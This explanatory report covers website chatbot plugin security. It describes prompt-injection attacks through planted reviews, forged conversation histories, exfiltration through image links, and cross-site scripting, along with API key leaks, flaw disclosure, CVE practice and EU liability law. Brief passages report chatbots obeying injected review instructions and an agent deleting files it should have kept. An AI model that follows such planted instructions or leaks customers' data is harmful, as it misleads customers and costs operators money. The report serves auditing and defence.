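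Asking the customer to confirm an action helps only if the customer would be the victim. It works well against a planted review containing instructions to cancel orders, but a dishonest customer will confirm an undeserved refund. Refunds therefore need a cap or the shop's approval. With the limits in the table, fraud through the chatbot can't cost the shop more than $100 a day, whatever instructions the model follows.

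A kettle shop's chatbot doesn't obviously need web search to answer questions about the shop's own products, so the shop can leave it off. Doing so would have stopped the attack in the water bottle shop, which depended on the search tool, and it keeps another source of outside text away from the model.

A chatbot can still misuse the permissions it has under these limits. In Leong's experiment, the agent often deleted files that it was allowed to delete but should have kept. Similarly, a planted review could make the shop's chatbot look up the current customer's order, which it is allowed to do, and then try to send the details elsewhere.

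### Treating the answer as untrusted

An attacker could steal a customer's order details by having the chatbot put them into the web address of an image. If the chat window displays images, the customer's browser will request that address without the customer clicking anything, which sends the details to whoever runs the server.

The plugin can prevent this by displaying only plain text and simple formatting, with no images from other sites. It should also remove links to any domain that the operator hasn't approved. In the water bottle experiment, this filter would have removed the competitor's links even after the model had followed the instructions in the review.

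A model's answer can also contain code. If a plugin inserts answers into the page as HTML, anyone who can influence an answer may be able to plant a script that the visitor's browser will run, an attack called cross-site scripting. The script can often do whatever the visitor could do on that site.

In September 2026, Drupal, another system for building websites, announced a flaw of this kind in its AI module. According to the advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), the module didn't clean up structured results properly in some older chatbot setups, which an attacker could exploit through a prompt injection in a site's editorial content. Drupal rated the flaw moderately critical, at 10 out of 25, because an attack would need extensive permissions and an uncommon configuration, and no public exploit existed. The flaw affects versions before 1.3.13 and 1.4.x versions before 1.4.8.

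The risk would be greater in a chatbot that displayed HTML and read customer reviews, because anyone who could post a review could try the attack. The solution is to escape the text before displaying it, as web developers have long done with comments. An auditor can test this on the private site by asking the chatbot to repeat harmless HTML, such as a bold tag around one word, and checking whether the word appears in bold. If the plugin deliberately supports bold text, the auditor also needs to test a tag that the plugin has no reason to allow.

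### Keeping API keys out of reach

Anyone who obtains the operator's API key can bypass the chatbot. P12 made the key easiest to steal by exposing it in the visitor's browser. Kaya and colleagues reported this, but the developer had fixed it only partly even after a second notice.

A key on the server can also be exposed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1336* (2026) describes a flaw in a WordPress chatbot plugin by AYS that let anyone view, replace or delete the stored OpenAI key without logging in. Version 2.7.5 fixed part of the problem, and version 2.7.6 fixed the rest. Replacing the key might be worse than stealing it, because the chatbot would keep working while visitors' messages went to the attacker's account.

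An attacker may not need to see the key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15241* (2026) describes a flaw in AI ChatBot for WooCommerce, a plugin for WordPress shops. Before version 4.8.4, one of the plugin's functions didn't check who was calling it, so strangers could send requests to the model at the owner's expense. They could also read text from the knowledge base if the owner had switched on an optional feature. Searching the page and its traffic for a key wouldn't reveal this flaw, so an auditor has to call each of the plugin's functions without logging in and see which ones respond.

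A stolen key still works after an update is installed, so the operator should cancel it with the provider, create a new one and check the account for unexplained usage. Each site should have its own key, with a monthly spending limit if the provider offers one. Limiting messages per visitor also helps, because someone without the key can still spend the operator's money by getting the chatbot to write code.

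Tool passwords have to stay out of the system prompt too. P1 adds its tool instructions there, so a developer might also include the password for the order database. The password belongs in the server's settings, where the code that runs the tool can read it but the model can't.

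## Reporting flaws and deciding who is responsible

An operator can cancel a stolen API key but usually can't change what the plugin accepts from a browser or how it labels scraped text. An auditor who finds a flaw in either has to get the plugin developer to fix it. Developers have fixed some of these flaws within weeks and left others unfixed for more than a year.

### What the developers did

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues sent technical write-ups of the history-forging flaw to the developers of all eight affected plugins. The developers of P1, P2, P7 and P12 replied within three days. The researchers also told some developers about other flaws. By the time the study appeared in November 2025, the results were as follows.

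| Flaw | Plugin | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Forged histories | P1 | Moved the history to its server by December 2024 |
| Forged histories | P2 | Added a warning to the log, but still accepts forged messages |
| Forged histories | P7, P12 | Replied, but made no repair |
| Forged histories | P4, P11, P16, P17 | Sent no reply within three days and made no repair |
| Scraped third-party content | P1, P2 | Nothing |
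| System prompt visible to visitors | P7 | Fixed it promptly |
| API key visible to visitors | P12 | Fixed it partly, even after a second notice |

P1 had about half of the exposed sites, so its developer's fix halved the number of exposed sites in roughly two months. The plugins of the four developers who replied accounted for about 90% of the exposed sites in August 2024. Developers who replied but didn't fix the flaw therefore left more sites exposed than developers who never replied. Still, the plugins of the four developers who never replied were spreading. Their markers were on about 700 sites in August 2024 and about 1,500 in April 2025.

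P7's developer hid the system prompt quickly but left the forging flaw open, probably because hiding a prompt is a small change, while moving the conversation history means redesigning how the chat works. P2's developer left the flaw open because some sites' workflows depend on editing old messages.

The study mentions reporting the scraping risk only to P1 and P2, although 15 plugins have it. The other 13 plugins had markers on about 6,400 sites in April 2025. Their developers may have first learned of the risk from the published paper, or may still not know about it.

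No developer appears to have announced another fix since then, but outsiders would struggle to recognise one because the study doesn't name the plugins. Withholding the names made sense while developers were working on fixes. Two years after the first reports, it mainly protects the developers who did nothing. Attackers can find the flaw in minutes by looking at a site's traffic, but operators who can't do that have no list to check. Naming P2 would draw attention to about 3,400 sites that may still have no fixed version to install, so the researchers should first give its developer a final deadline.

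People who report chatbot flaws can also get a hostile response. Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar on June 11, 2025, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. It heard nothing for almost a month, until it found the company's head of security on LinkedIn. Eurostar had apparently outsourced its reporting process around then and had no record of the warnings. Pen Test Partners says a Eurostar security executive then suggested that continuing to draw attention to the flaws could look like blackmail, an account SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported. Eurostar says the chatbot put no data at risk, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them that December.

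Even a company with a disclosure policy can mishandle a report. An auditor should keep dated copies of every message, try a second contact if the first doesn't reply within a week or two, and never mention payment and a publication date in the same message.

### What to put in a report

A good report lets the developer reproduce the flaw without interpreting the chatbot's wording. A report on a forged history might contain the following, using invented results for the kettle shop.

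| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Setup | Plugin version, test date, model, private installation with default settings |
| Change | In the browser's request, an earlier assistant message names a 2.3-litre kettle instead of a 1.7-litre one |
| Result | The chatbot repeats 2.3 litres in 10 of 10 runs, and in 0 of 10 without the change |
| Direct evidence | The model provider's log shows the altered message under the assistant role |
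| Cause | The server passes on the browser's message list without checking it |
| Consequences | Visitors can also add system messages, and this site has a tool that posts to Slack |
| Who is exposed | Every site with this version, because the attack needs no login or special setting |
| Suggested repair | Store the history on the server, or sign it |

Auditors should take the most care when describing a flaw's consequences, because developers often dismiss a report that describes what might happen if the chatbot had more powers. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, wants researchers to consider how likely a real installation is to be exposed, whether other controls already limit the damage, and whether the issue matters in practice. It discourages assigning CVE numbers to flaws that arise only in unsupported or unrealistic setups. An auditor should therefore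 say if a chatbot has no tools, which lowers the flaw's severity but makes the report more believable.

The report should set a date for publishing the flaw. The security industry commonly allows ninety days, and P1's repair took less time. If the developer of a WordPress plugin doesn't answer, the auditor can contact the team that runs the WordPress plugin directory or a company such as Wordfence that handles reports about plugins. National cybersecurity agencies can also help, as INCIBE did when it coordinated the publication of two flaws in a chatbot called Millie.

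### How a flaw gets a CVE number

The catalogue gives each flaw an identifier, so that developers, operators and scanning tools can all use the same name for it. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers. Some are software companies that cover flaws in their own products, while others cover a whole class of products, such as WordPress plugins.

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* separate the decision about whether something is a vulnerability from the assignment of a number, and include a procedure for disputes. In practice, a flaw in a chatbot plugin goes through these steps:

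1. The auditor sends the report to the numbering authority that covers the product.
2. That authority decides whether the flaw qualifies, and has the first chance to assign a number or refuse.
3. If it refuses, another authority whose remit covers the product can assign one.
4. MITRE, the nonprofit that acts as a last resort for much of the program, typically steps in when the supplier has no numbering authority of its own or after a valid dispute.
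5. The authority publishes a record with the product's name, the affected versions, a description and a public reference.

An authority can't refuse to assign a number merely because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI, so hosted chatbots qualify too. A number is less useful to customers of hosted chatbots, though, because they have no update to install. It would be most useful for P2, because the tools that check plugin versions could then warn the sites that use it.

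Kaya and colleagues mention no CVE number for the history-forging flaw in any of the eight plugins. Chatbot plugins do receive CVE numbers, mostly for ordinary web flaws. Wordfence's *Kognetiks Chatbot for WordPress* lists nine for one plugin with about 600 active installations. Two are for flaws that let strangers upload arbitrary files, and none is for forged histories. Related flaws in message handling have also received numbers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59714* (2026) describes one in Open WebUI, a platform that organisations run on their own servers. Any logged-in user could overwrite messages in private channels they didn't belong to, because the software never checked that the message identifier in a request matched the channel.

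### Whether prompt injection is a flaw in the product

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) says that prompt injection is possible because language models cannot distinguish data from instructions, which it calls a fundamental limitation. On this view, every version of every chatbot has the problem, so a CVE number for prompt injection in one product is of little use.

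Numbering authorities sometimes assign a number anyway. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026) gives separate numbers to two flaws. One was a plain prompt injection, in which a visitor got the chatbot to do unrelated tasks at the company's expense by wording a question so that the model would carry out an instruction if the answer was true. The other let anyone who had a conversation's identifier read that conversation. The advisory rates the injection 8.7 out of 10 and the leak of private conversations 7.0.

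That ranking is hard to defend. An attacker needed to obtain an identifier first, which lowers the second score, but a stranger reading private chats seems worse than a visitor getting off-topic answers. According to the advisory, version 3.6.0 also fixed both flaws. A developer can completely fix a missing ownership check, but a change that blocks one way of phrasing an injection may not block another. An operator who reads "fixed" could easily assume that injection is no longer possible.

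The official catalogue of weakness types takes a more useful approach. One entry, shown in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products whose prompts leave the model unable to distinguish the user's text from the developer's instructions. This puts the blame on how the product builds the prompt, which a developer can change. By mid-October 2026, only 19 CVE records cited the entry. Most of the recent ones concern agents that can take actions, including an Amazon tool that runs Python code and a media manager that can run any command on its host computer. In those cases the harm comes from what the developer chose to let the model do.

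A CVE Program working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, which covers prompt injection among other subjects. According to CVE Board minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models.

A missing integrity check is much more clearly a security flaw than a chatbot's response to a cleverly worded message. The auditor can prove the check is missing from a log, whatever the model answers. Only the operator and the plugin should be able to write system messages, so a visitor who writes one has bypassed a restriction the software should have enforced. The developer can fix the flaw completely with methods that web developers have used for decades.

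Spring, which makes a widely used framework for Java applications, has already accepted responsibility for a similar flaw. One of its components copied the saved conversation into the system prompt as plain text. In May 2026, Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026) warned that a user's stored message could later influence the model in unintended ways. The company rated the flaw high severity and released fixed versions of its software rather than blaming the model.

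Accepting forged conversation histories is a security flaw because the operator pays for the misuse and loses control of the chatbot's instructions. There are still good reasons to give it a low severity score on a chatbot that only produces text. People who forge a history usually fool only their own chat. They don't see anyone else's data or enter anyone else's account, and many bug bounty programs reject flaws that people can use only against themselves. Even the system prompt may be of little value to them, since Anthropic publishes the ones for its own Claude apps. If the chatbot can post a link in a company's Slack, the score should be higher because other people are also at risk.

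Planted reviews can involve both a flaw in the plugin and a limitation of the model. If a plugin appends customers' reviews to the system prompt, that is a defect its developer can fix, and it should get a CVE number. If the plugin puts approved reviews in tool messages and the model still follows an instruction in one of them, the remaining problem is mostly a limitation of the model.

### Who can see, repair and pay for each flaw

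| Flaw | Who caused it | Who can see it | Who can repair it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server accepts a forged history | Plugin developer | Anyone who inspects and alters the traffic, but not an operator who reads only the dashboard | Plugin developer | Operator, plus staff or customers if the chatbot has tools |
| The scraper collects reviews | Plugin developer, and the operator who switched it on | An operator who runs a test, since few dashboards show retrieved text | Developer for every site, operator for its own | Misled customers, then the operator |
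| Reviews enter the system prompt | Plugin developer | An operator with access to the model provider's logs | Plugin developer | Misled customers, then the operator |
| A tool has too much freedom | Whoever wrote the tool | The tool's author, or an auditor who reads its code | The tool's author, or the operator by switching it off | Customers, staff and the operator |
| Strangers can use the API key | Plugin developer | Anyone who tests the plugin's functions, or the operator from unexplained charges | Developer fixes the code, operator replaces the key | Operator |
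| The model obeys hostile text with the correct label | The attacker, and partly the model provider | Anyone who tests the chatbot | Provider can reduce it, developer and operator can limit the damage | Customers and the operator |

The operator bears some of the loss in every row, but in most rows needs the developer to fix the cause. The developer loses little when a customer's chatbot misbehaves, unless the customer notices and cancels. Developers therefore have little incentive to fix flaws, and arguments about responsibility are largely about who should change that.

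### The website operator

The operator picked the plugin, chose to replace some of its staff's work with a chatbot, and keeps the profit from the chatbot's sales. A shop that hired a careless assistant would have to accept the consequences, and it seems odd to hold a shop less responsible for an unreliable chatbot.

The operator's best defense is that it had no way to tell a safe plugin from an unsafe one. The most popular plugins in the study had the forging flaw, and their dashboards hid it. Many operators also struggle to keep a chatbot running, and those who haven't noticed that theirs has stopped working won't be checking message roles.

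This reply is valid against other businesses but not against the customer, who had even less choice of plugin. It makes sense for the shop to compensate a misled customer and then try to recover the money from the developer. The shop is also to blame for its own decisions, such as letting the scraper visit review pages after learning of the risk, or giving the chatbot a refund tool without a cap.

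### The plugin developer

The argument for holding the plugin developer responsible for the flaw that allows forged histories is nearly conclusive, because the developer alone decides what the browser sends and what the server accepts. The developer's default settings also matter more than the operator's judgment, since most operators barely change them.

P2's developer has a fair point that a sudden change could break customers' sites, but an optional setting for the few sites that need to edit messages would solve that problem. Small developers can add that they copied patterns from model providers' sample code, which often leaves out security checks, and that a free plugin brings in no money to pay for an audit. Those reasons explain how the flaw got in, but they don't explain why it was still there a year after somebody reported it.

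The developer has a better defence when it comes to planted reviews. It can't know which parts of a website the owner vouches for, and some operators want the chatbot to discuss reviews. That defence would be more convincing if the plugins had a setting that left out reviews unless the operator chose to include them, because the operator knows the site.

### The model provider

Providers' defaults can make carelessly written plugins safer. In the 2025 experiments, the Claude and Gemini models rejected a second system message, so the same defective plugin was safer with them than with OpenAI's models. Anthropic has since dropped some of this protection in its newer models.

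A provider can reply that it never sees the visitor and can't recognise a forged assistant message, which even the old limit let through. It can add that developers who want a safe history can already store it on the provider's servers.

Both points are right, but a provider could still reject any system message after the first by default and let developers turn the feature on for their accounts. This would barely inconvenience honest developers, since those whose plugins need the feature are few and could turn it on in a minute. Providers could also sign their models' replies, as Microsoft proposed. Anthropic checks the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, which shows that a provider can police a conversation's history when it has a commercial reason to.

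### The plugin marketplace

WordPress's plugin directory could do more about these flaws than its small role so far suggests. Three WordPress plugins, P2, P7 and P12, accounted for about 4,200 of the 5,700 sites still exposed in April 2025, or roughly three quarters. The directory's team can close a plugin's page, which stops new downloads. Its reviewers could also refuse any chatbot plugin that passes system or assistant messages from the browser to a model, which they could check by reading a short piece of code.

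But closing P2's page would not protect sites that already have the plugin, and could cut them off from the update that fixes the flaw. The directory also holds tens of thousands of plugins, which volunteers help to review, and a long list of such rules would slow every honest developer. The directory has no control over hosted products, which operators buy directly. A deadline followed by closure would be reasonable for a flaw that a developer has acknowledged and left open for two years, but too drastic for one that has just been reported.

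### When a planted review misleads a customer

Suppose the kettle shop accepts returns for 30 days, and somebody posts a review claiming that it now accepts them for 90. The scraper collects the review. A customer asks the chatbot about returns, and it answers "90 days". The customer buys a kettle and tries to return it after 75 days, but the shop refuses.

The best-known decision on a similar dispute is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But the airline didn't give refunds after travel, as explained on another page of its site, which the chatbot's answer linked to.

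Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about CA$812, including interest and fees.

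The kettle shop would probably lose too. The customer asked an ordinary question, relied on the answer and lost money. A correct returns page elsewhere on the site wouldn't help much, since Air Canada lost despite publishing the correct policy. Unlike the airline, the shop could argue that an outsider planted the falsehood. Negligent misrepresentation requires a lack of reasonable care, so a shop that had excluded reviews and suffered an unforeseeable failure might escape liability. A shop that let strangers' text into its chatbot without any check would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care, especially if an auditor had warned it.

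The Air Canada decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence about how its chatbot worked. No plugin developer took part, so the decision doesn't settle whether the shop could recover the money from the developer. That would depend on their contract, and software terms often cap the developer's liability at a small amount.

A false claim about the product itself could be easier for an EU customer to act on. Under the 2019 directive on the sale of goods, a product must have the qualities a buyer can reasonably expect, taking into account public statements by the seller or on its behalf. If the shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a kettle works on induction, the customer can probably demand a remedy without proving negligence, regardless of where the chatbot found the claim.

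### Product liability, data protection and the AI Act

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive mostly doesn't cover the planted review, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A customer who misses out on a refund gets nothing from it. The directive does expressly treat software as a product, including software supplied as an online service, so the developer of a defective plugin could be liable without fault for the kinds of harm it covers. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

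The result might differ if the planted review claimed that a customer could safely heat the kettle empty, and a kitchen caught fire. The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the damage, so the attacker's role wouldn't by itself excuse the developer. The developer would argue that the harm came from bad information, not a defective product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that a faulty health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat a chatbot's answer the same way. The new directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect some hobbyists but few developers of plugins with a paid version.

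Data protection law doesn't help with a false returns policy either, because no personal data leaks. It applies if the planted text makes the chatbot reveal a customer's order, or if the scraper has picked up email addresses and old support conversations, as Kaya and colleagues found on live sites. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A hosted plugin's developer is normally a processor, which handles data on the shop's behalf, and so needs a contract with the shop and suitable security. A WordPress plugin developer who never receives visitors' data is generally neither, but the model provider that receives the chats is still a processor.

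A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, so an operator should check the current text. A shop whose plugin keeps no record of retrieved passages may struggle to work out what leaked.

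The EU's AI Act adds little here, because a shop can comply with it fully while its chatbot gives customers planted answers. Article 50, which applies from August 2, 2026, requires chatbot suppliers to design their chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the Act would not change that date. The Act's requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity apply only to high-risk systems, and a chatbot that answers questions about a shop's products isn't one.

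### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law most likely to change how plugin developers behave. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers that sell software or hardware in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the Act's other duties start on December 11, 2027. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the following reporting deadlines.

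| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Manufacturers file these reports through a single online platform, which is now running (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users, so a shop should hear about a serious flaw from the plugin's developer. Small companies can't be fined just for missing the 24-hour deadline.

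Under the Act's definition, set out in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), the duty to report depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. An auditor's report about a private installation doesn't meet that test. The extraction of 219 system prompts wouldn't either, since the researchers weren't malicious.

If an operator sends P2's developer a warning log that shows an attacker forging messages, the developer may have to file its first report within a day, assuming it sells the plugin in the EU. The log entry alone might not be enough, because a legitimate workflow could also trigger the warning. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports, although manufacturers don't have to search old products for flaws.

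The planted review is a less certain case. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a scraper that feeds strangers' text to the model could well qualify. A developer might argue that a false sentence in a review is a lie, not an attack on software. That argument would be much weaker if the review contained instructions to the chatbot. Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers unsure how to classify an event can report it voluntarily, which is probably the sensible choice for a developer with evidence of a planted review.

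Some plugins may fall outside the Act. It doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, and it generally treats a pure online service differently from a product. A WordPress plugin with a paid version is fairly clearly a product. A hosted chatbot made up of a script and the developer's server is harder to classify. If the developer also distributes an installable WordPress plugin that depends on the server, the server probably counts as part of that product.

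From December 2027, the Act will also require that new products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, and that manufacturers have a contact address and a policy for handling reports. Products will also have to protect the data they store, transmit and process from unauthorised changes if the risk assessment shows that this is relevant. A plugin that accepts any conversation history a visitor invents would probably not meet that requirement.
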